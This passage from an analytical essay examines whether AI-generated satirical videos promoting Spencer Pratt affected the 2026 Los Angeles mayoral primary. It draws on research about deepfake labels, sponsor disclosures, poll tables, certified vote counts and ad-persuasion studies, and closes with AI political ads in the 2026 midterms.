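The weaker effect that Wittenberg and colleagues found gives a much lower estimate. Suppose half the audience would believe a claim without a label, and degrees of belief follow a bell curve. Lowering belief by 0.14 standard deviations then reduces the share of believers from 50 to about 44.4 percent, or by about 56,000 people in an audience of a million. This estimate already accounts for people who overlooked the label. It is probably the more realistic of the two for social media, because the label was a small banner under a post, not a warning that people had to read first. If the platform labels only half of the fakes, the average benefit per fake is half as large.

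### Labels on open fantasy

The calculation gives a very different result for the Batman video. Nobody has measured how many viewers thought the palace scene was real, but 2 percent seems a generous estimate. In an audience of a million, that would be 20,000 people, and the other 980,000 would already know the scene was fake. If 63 percent of the 20,000 noticed a label, and it reduced belief by the same proportion as in the vegan experiment, about 4,500 people would change their minds.

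Wittenberg and colleagues caution that they tested only misleading images, and that researchers still need to study how labels affect AI content made for entertainment. Clark and Lewandowsky doubt that reactions to satirical deepfakes carry over to serious ones, so findings about serious deepfakes may not apply to satirical ones either. YouTube currently makes a similar distinction. According to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, it labels photorealistic AI content prominently but puts the notice for unrealistic content only in the expanded description.

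The Star Wars video can leave viewers suspecting arson even when they know it is fiction, and a label may also do little to change that. The closest evidence comes from written arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some were told that AI had written the message, and others that a human expert had. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports that 92 percent believed the label, yet the messages moved opinions by almost 10 points regardless of the label.

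This makes sense, because an argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. A caricature works somewhat similarly, since viewers can accept its portrayal of the mayor while knowing that a computer drew it. But a reasoned message about college sports is very different from a video with Darth Vader in it. An experiment that showed people the Star Wars video with and without a label, then asked them who was to blame for the fire, would be much better evidence.

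### Murphy's three complaints

The videos would still be deepfakes under the likeness definition if they were labeled, since a labeled imitation of Newsom still imitates him. Under the deception definition, a label matters only where viewers might be fooled. Among Curran's videos, the main risk is an excerpt from the mock Bass commercial, which would need the label in the picture itself.

Murphy's complaint about the missing disclaimer is the one a label would have answered directly. A label could also discourage people from making a video at all. Megan Sullivan, a media consultant, told Campaigns & Elections that the small "AI GENERATED" on the Republican video of Schumer wasn't enough, and that the committee wouldn't have made the video if it had been forced to label it properly. That might be true of a video whose makers want it to pass for real, but a label seems unlikely to have discouraged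 Curran, who was already well known for his AI films.

Murphy also wanted to know who was paying, and an AI label wouldn't have told him. California has a separate notice for that, which the FPPC's 2025 disclosure chart gives as "Paid for by" followed by the committee's name. If Curran covered his own costs, there was no committee to name. Sponsor notices may not do much for ordinary viewers. *Cue to Trust?*, an experiment with unfamiliar campaigners, found no evidence that such notices make an advertiser seem more trustworthy. But they can be useful even if almost nobody reads them, because a single reporter can use the committee's name to look up its filings, as happened with the unions' ad against Pratt.

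## Whether the videos changed votes

People who said the Pratt videos "worked" could have meant that many people watched them, that they changed what the candidates argued about, or that they changed how people voted. There is strong evidence that many people watched, thin evidence that the videos changed the candidates' arguments, and even weaker evidence that they changed votes. After the primary, some writers still claimed that the videos had helped Pratt, while others claimed that they had hurt him.

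### Attention

The Batman video drew 5 million views on X, but most of those viewers probably couldn't vote for Pratt. If the views had come evenly from the whole country, fewer than 60,000 would have come from Los Angeles, which has a little over 1 percent of the American population. Almost 854,000 people voted for mayor there in June. Angelenos surely watched more than their share, and some saw the video on other platforms or on the news, but nobody has published a better estimate.

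Pratt became much better known that spring. In March, 55 percent of likely voters had no opinion of him, according to polls by the Institute of Governmental Studies at the University of California, Berkeley, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Poll shows Bass, Raman and Pratt in tight race for mayor* (2026). By late May, only about 18 percent had no opinion. Over the same period, his unfavorable rating rose 29 points, from 28 to 57 percent, while his favorable rating rose about 8 points, from about 17 to 25 percent.

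That would hurt a candidate who needs a majority, but Pratt needed only second place in June to reach the runoff. The same May poll showed him losing a runoff to Bass by 47 percent to 29, and to Raman by 45 to 28. His unpopularity wasn't all due to the videos, since voters were also learning that he was a Republican whom Trump liked.

### The subject of the race

The videos made AI a minor issue in the campaign. Bass had to answer questions about them on CNN, and Raman attacked Pratt over Hollywood jobs. Shortly before the primary, she released an ad whose last frame read, "No AI was used in the making of this video."

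It is much harder to show that the videos changed the rest of the argument. Raman's ad was about homelessness and the handling of the Palisades fire. Bill Scher, politics editor of Washington Monthly, said these were the same themes Pratt had stressed. But both were leading issues before Curran posted anything, and any challenger would have raised them against Bass. Bass's main television ad, in which she spoke to the camera about a two-year drop in homelessness, is what one would expect from a mayor who had promised to reduce it.

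Any effect the videos had on the debate seems to have ended with Pratt's campaign. In the fall, Bass and Raman argued about housing density, and Bass faced questions about another fire, at a warehouse in Boyle Heights. Counting news stories or debate questions before and after May 5 would be a better test of the videos' effect, but no one seems to have done this.

### The polls and the count

An effect on votes might show up in the polls. *Bass leads the pack for LA mayor in new poll* (Haskell, 2026) reported Berkeley's March results, which predate the Batman video by almost two months. Emerson College Polling's *Bass leads primary for LA Mayor with 30% support* covers the first survey after the video. PUP Research polled for the conservative site Townhall, and McLaughlin & Associates, a Republican firm, polled for the California Post (Delfin, 2026, *Democrats Are Ditching Karen Bass—and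 Rallying Behind Spencer Pratt*). The table gives support and margins of error in percentage points.

| Pollster | Dates (2026) | Voters polled | Margin of error | Bass | Raman | Pratt | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerson | March 7–9 | about 350 | 5.2 | 20 | 9 | 10 | 51 |
| Berkeley | March 9–15 | 840 | about 3.4 | 25 | 17 | 14 | 26 |
| UCLA | March 15–29 | 813 | 4.0 | 25 | 9 | 11 | 40 |
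| Emerson | May 9–10 | 350 | 5.2 | 30 | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| PUP Research | May 14–18 | 600 | 4.0 | 23.5 | 12.7 | 21.2 | – |
| Cygnal | May 15–18 | 500 | 4.4 | 25 | 18 | 22 | 25 |
| Berkeley | May 19–24 | 1,351 | 3.0 | 26 | 25 | 22 | 10 |
| McLaughlin | late May | about 400 | 4.9 | 29.5 | 23.4 | 30.1 | – |
| Certified result | June 2 | – | – | 34.3 | 29.0 | 25.5 | – |

The figures marked "about" are estimates based on the relation between sample size and margin of error. Emerson's May poll sampled 1,000 voters statewide, of whom 350 lived in Los Angeles. Some lists of polls give the statewide figure as the sample size.

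Los Angeles County certified the primary on June 26, with a countywide turnout of 37.81 percent, according to the Registrar-Recorder/County Clerk's *Certified Election Results for the 2026 Statewide Direct Primary Election* (2026). In the county's *Final Official Statement of Votes Cast* (2026), the district totals add up to 292,593 votes for Bass, 247,781 for Raman and 217,977 for Pratt, who missed the runoff by 29,804 votes. Press counts had put Pratt at about 25.8 percent, and his certified share was 25.5 percent.

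Pratt's support clearly rose between March and May. He gained 8 points in the Berkeley polls and 12 in Emerson's, too much to put down to sampling error. But many undecided voters made up their minds in those weeks, which lifted Raman and, in Emerson's polls, Bass as well. One way to allow for this is to count only voters who had chosen a candidate. In the Berkeley polls, Pratt's share of those voters was:

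- March: 14 ÷ (100 − 26) = 18.9 percent
- May: 22 ÷ (100 − 10) = 24.4 percent

By this measure, Pratt gained 5.5 points in the Berkeley polls and 5.8 in Emerson's. Raman, who had no viral AI videos, gained 4.8 and 4.3. If any challenger to an unpopular mayor could have expected gains like hers that spring, only about one point of Pratt's gain is left to explain by anything specific to him, and polls this size can't detect a one-point difference. The comparison is crude because Raman had strengths and problems of her own, but it makes Pratt's jump from 14 to 22 percent look much less remarkable.

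The timing of Pratt's rise doesn't suggest that the videos won votes either. None of these polls was taken between March 29 and May 9, so his support could have risen at any time in those six weeks, and the Batman video was online for only the last few days. Curran then released the Star Wars video and most of the others, but Pratt's support stayed at 21 or 22 percent in every poll except McLaughlin's. Emerson already had him at 26 percent among voters who had chosen a candidate on May 10, almost exactly his final share. The later videos may have kept some supporters from leaving, but they don't seem to have won him many new ones.

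The polls don't show that the videos damaged Bass. Her unfavorable rating was 56 percent in March and 57 percent in late May, after three weeks of videos depicting her as the Joker and Darth Vader. She lost to Raman in November by 617,168 votes to 506,099, or 54.9 percent to 45.1. But the videos probably don't explain Raman's victory, because they ridiculed her too, and Pratt, the candidate they promoted, had dropped out five months earlier.

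### Other events in the same weeks

Even a sharp jump in Pratt's support on May 6 would have had several possible causes. The Airstream advertisement, which had a larger audience than any of the AI videos, came out in late April. Harris endorsed Bass on May 4, and the unions' backhanded ad against Pratt was circulating by May 5. The only debate to include Pratt and both of his rivals took place on May 6. Emerson began polling on May 9.

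The debate is a strong alternative explanation for Pratt's gains. The Los Angeles Times reported that a "huge influx" of contributions to Pratt followed it, and the campaigns of both Bass and Pratt said that Raman was faltering after a lackluster performance. By May 16 Pratt had reported raising $3.26 million, slightly more than Bass. But the Batman video circulated widely that same week, and it may have led some of those donors to Pratt.

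Asking voters whether they had seen the videos wouldn't have shown whether the videos changed votes, because people who already liked Pratt were more likely to watch. A pollster could have shown the Batman video to a random half of a sample of Los Angeles voters and something unrelated to the other half, then asked everyone whom they supported, but there is no sign that anyone did. That experiment would have measured the immediate effect of one viewing, though not the effect of a month of jokes, arguments and news stories about the video.

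### Scher's comparison with Caruso

Scher argued that the videos "did not give Pratt a boost, just the opposite." He noted that Pratt did well in the wealthy Westside, as Rick Caruso had in 2022, but got only about 26 percent of the primary vote, compared with Caruso's 36 percent.

This argument depends on Pratt getting roughly Caruso's 36 percent without the videos, which there are several reasons to doubt. Caruso is a billionaire who spent roughly $40 million before the 2022 primary, most of it his own money, while Pratt had spent $3.7 million by the end of June. Caruso had also left the Republican Party years earlier and registered as a Democrat before he ran, although Scher calls him a Republican. Pratt was a registered Republican whom Trump had spoken well of, in a year when that was a liability in Los Angeles.

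The field was also different. Caruso ran for an open seat in 2022, and the third-place candidate got less than 8 percent. Pratt ran against a sitting mayor and Raman, who took 29 percent. Pratt received 217,977 votes, only about 14,500 fewer than Caruso, but turnout was higher in 2026, so vote share is the fairer measure.

Scher's method gives the opposite result if Pratt is compared with Kevin James, a Republican lawyer and radio host who ran for mayor in 2013. James had far less money than Caruso and got about 16 percent in the primary. By this comparison, the videos would have gained Pratt more than nine points. That inference would be just as bad, because James and Pratt also differed in many ways besides the AI videos.

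Scher also pointed out that both candidates who reached the runoff had avoided AI, but none of the eleven candidates eliminated along with Pratt became known for AI videos. His better argument is that the videos could have hurt Pratt because AI video still looks fake and voters who worry about AI would distrust a candidate who relied on it. Meghan Daum, who wanted Pratt to win, had the same fear about undecided voters, and the New York University experiment on labeled ads suggests that using AI can make people view a candidate somewhat less favorably.

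To have kept Pratt out of the runoff, the videos would have had to drive away almost 30,000 people who would otherwise have voted for him, about one for every seven who did. If those people had switched to Raman, half as many would have been enough, since each switch would have changed the margin by two votes. Both numbers are possible, but there is no direct evidence for either. Scher acknowledged that one campaign is too little to support a general conclusion about AI ads.

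### The case that the videos helped

The opposite view is that the videos made a man with no political record a serious contender. Schneid wrote that Pratt's campaign gained traction on social media "in part" through AI ads that his supporters made and he promoted. This modest claim about social media is probably true. The headline goes further and says the videos "boosted" the campaign, which readers may take to mean that they won votes.

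Karen North, the USC professor, thought the videos communicated well. She told Schneid that they turn a narrative into a "snackable, digestible story" that people understand at a glance. But she attributed Pratt's rise to his account of losing his home in the Palisades fire and of the leaders who he said had failed him, not to the videos.

The popularity of the filmed Airstream ad supports North's view, because the ad tells the story of the fire without AI. But her view doesn't easily explain why Pratt, who launched his campaign on the fire's first anniversary in January, was polling at only 10 to 14 percent two months later. The story was already available, so something in April or May must have brought it to more people or made it more convincing. The AI videos may have contributed, along with the Airstream ad, the clippers and the debate. North could fairly reply that all of these worked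 because voters found the story persuasive.

In Emerson's May poll, Pratt had 13 percent of voters under 40 and 25 percent of those over 60. Raman led among voters under 40 with 31 percent. If AI clips on social media had been driving Pratt's support, one might expect him to do best among the young. But these subgroups are small, and young voters in Los Angeles lean left, so the videos could have raised his support among them from an even lower level.

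The videos might also have helped by getting existing sympathizers to vote. According to the county's figures, Pratt received about 37 percent of in-person ballots, more than either rival, but only 22 percent of mail ballots. Late enthusiasm could explain that gap, but a simpler explanation is that many Republicans prefer to vote in person. His support also ranged from about 41 percent on the western edge of the San Fernando Valley to 14 percent in the part of South Los Angeles within the 43rd congressional district, though people in both places could watch the same videos.

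### How much political ads persuade

Research on ordinary political ads suggests how large an effect the videos could plausibly have had. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign in experiments with about 34,000 people. They reported in 2020 that watching an ad changed a candidate's favorability by an average of about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and vote choice by an average of less than one percentage point. It made little difference who sponsored the ad, whether it was positive or negative, or who was watching.

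Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reached a similar conclusion in 2018 from 49 field experiments, in which campaigns had contacted voters by mail, phone, home visits or ads. Their best estimate was that this contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Most voters in those elections already know which party they prefer, and new information seldom changes their minds.

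There are good reasons to expect a video to sway more voters in a mayoral race than in a presidential one. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measure contests, where voters can't rely on party labels. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw later found that television ads had larger effects in lower-level races than in presidential ones. The Los Angeles ballot listed no parties, and a quarter of likely voters were undecided in the March Berkeley poll.

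However, news stories routinely called Pratt a Republican, and Raman called him "Trumpian", so voters had much of the information that a party label would have given them. Adam Miller's campaign also gives reason not to expect too much from local advertising. Miller, a technology entrepreneur, put $4 million of his own money into the race after the March Berkeley poll had him at 6 percent. He was at 5 percent in May and finished with 3.5 percent.

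Effects can also fade quickly. During the 2006 race for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw persuaded Rick Perry's campaign to let them randomize where and when about $2 million of its ads ran. The ads raised Perry's support in the polls by a large amount, but most of the gain was gone within about a week. The Batman video came out four weeks before the primary, when Californians were just receiving their mail ballots. Anyone who voted right away did so soon after it appeared, but by June any effect it had could have faded, unless the later videos renewed it.

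Even if half of the 854,000 people who voted for mayor watched at least one of the videos, which seems generous, the videos would have needed to win Pratt the votes of 11 percent of those viewers, or about 47,000 people, to account for his whole gain of 5.5 points among voters who had chosen a candidate. To cost him the runoff, they would have needed to drive away about 7 percent of viewers. Either effect would be several times the effect Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found for the average ad. An effect of 1 percent, or about 4,300 votes, would be much more plausible, but no poll could have detected it.

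Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth, told the Los Angeles Times that there is "a lot more fear about the effects of AI in politics than evidence". That seems true of this race, and the hopes of Pratt's admirers also seem to exceed the evidence.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns across the country used AI ads in the months after Pratt's defeat. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research lab that tracks political advertising, had counted 164 by early September, with an estimated $80 million spent on them. A month later, its co-director Travis Ridout put the total at more than 200 ads and more than $100 million, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026).

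Estimates of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms kept rising. The New York Times reported a widely repeated figure of $137 million on October 16, in an article excerpted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited a total of $187 million compiled by Poynter, a journalism institute. This was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 cycle, so campaigns spent at most about $62,000 promoting such ads in that cycle. The $187 million was less than 2 percent of the more than $10 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact estimated for all campaign advertising.

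Republican campaigns and allied committees ran most of the AI ads, over 80 percent according to the Times and 90 percent according to a later figure from Poynter. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, Ridout and Franz (2026) and their colleague Erika Franklin Fowler wrote that many of the ads didn't disclose their use of AI, and blamed the patchwork of state laws. Some campaigns showed a notice, but late in the ad. In one of Ken Paxton's ads, an AI-generated James Talarico sits at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis, and the notice appears only after 20 seconds.

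In September, NPR's *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that it was still unclear whether such ads would get people to vote. After the election, NPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) based its conclusion partly on the Senate race in Texas, which was won by Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try.

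Talarico won despite the ads against him, but he might have won by more without them. Republicans bought most of the AI ads and suffered heavy losses nationally, but the president's party usually loses ground in midterms anyway. Thomas Massie's defeat in Kentucky, after an AI ad about his love life, is equally weak evidence that such ads work. Comparing similar races with and without AI ads would be more informative, especially if the comparison accounted for each side's spending.

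The midterm record is also an imperfect guide to the Pratt videos, because most of the money went to ads that campaigns and committees paid to distribute. A campaign that buys television time chooses where and when its ad runs, and it reaches people who weren't looking for the ad and may dislike the candidate. Pratt's reposts went first to his followers, many of them far from Los Angeles, and then to people who got them from friends or the platforms. That probably made the videos worse at reaching undecided voters in the city. But a friend's recommendation may persuade people more than a commercial does, and television news replayed parts of the videos for free. A count of advertising dollars would leave out Curran's films, however many people watched them.
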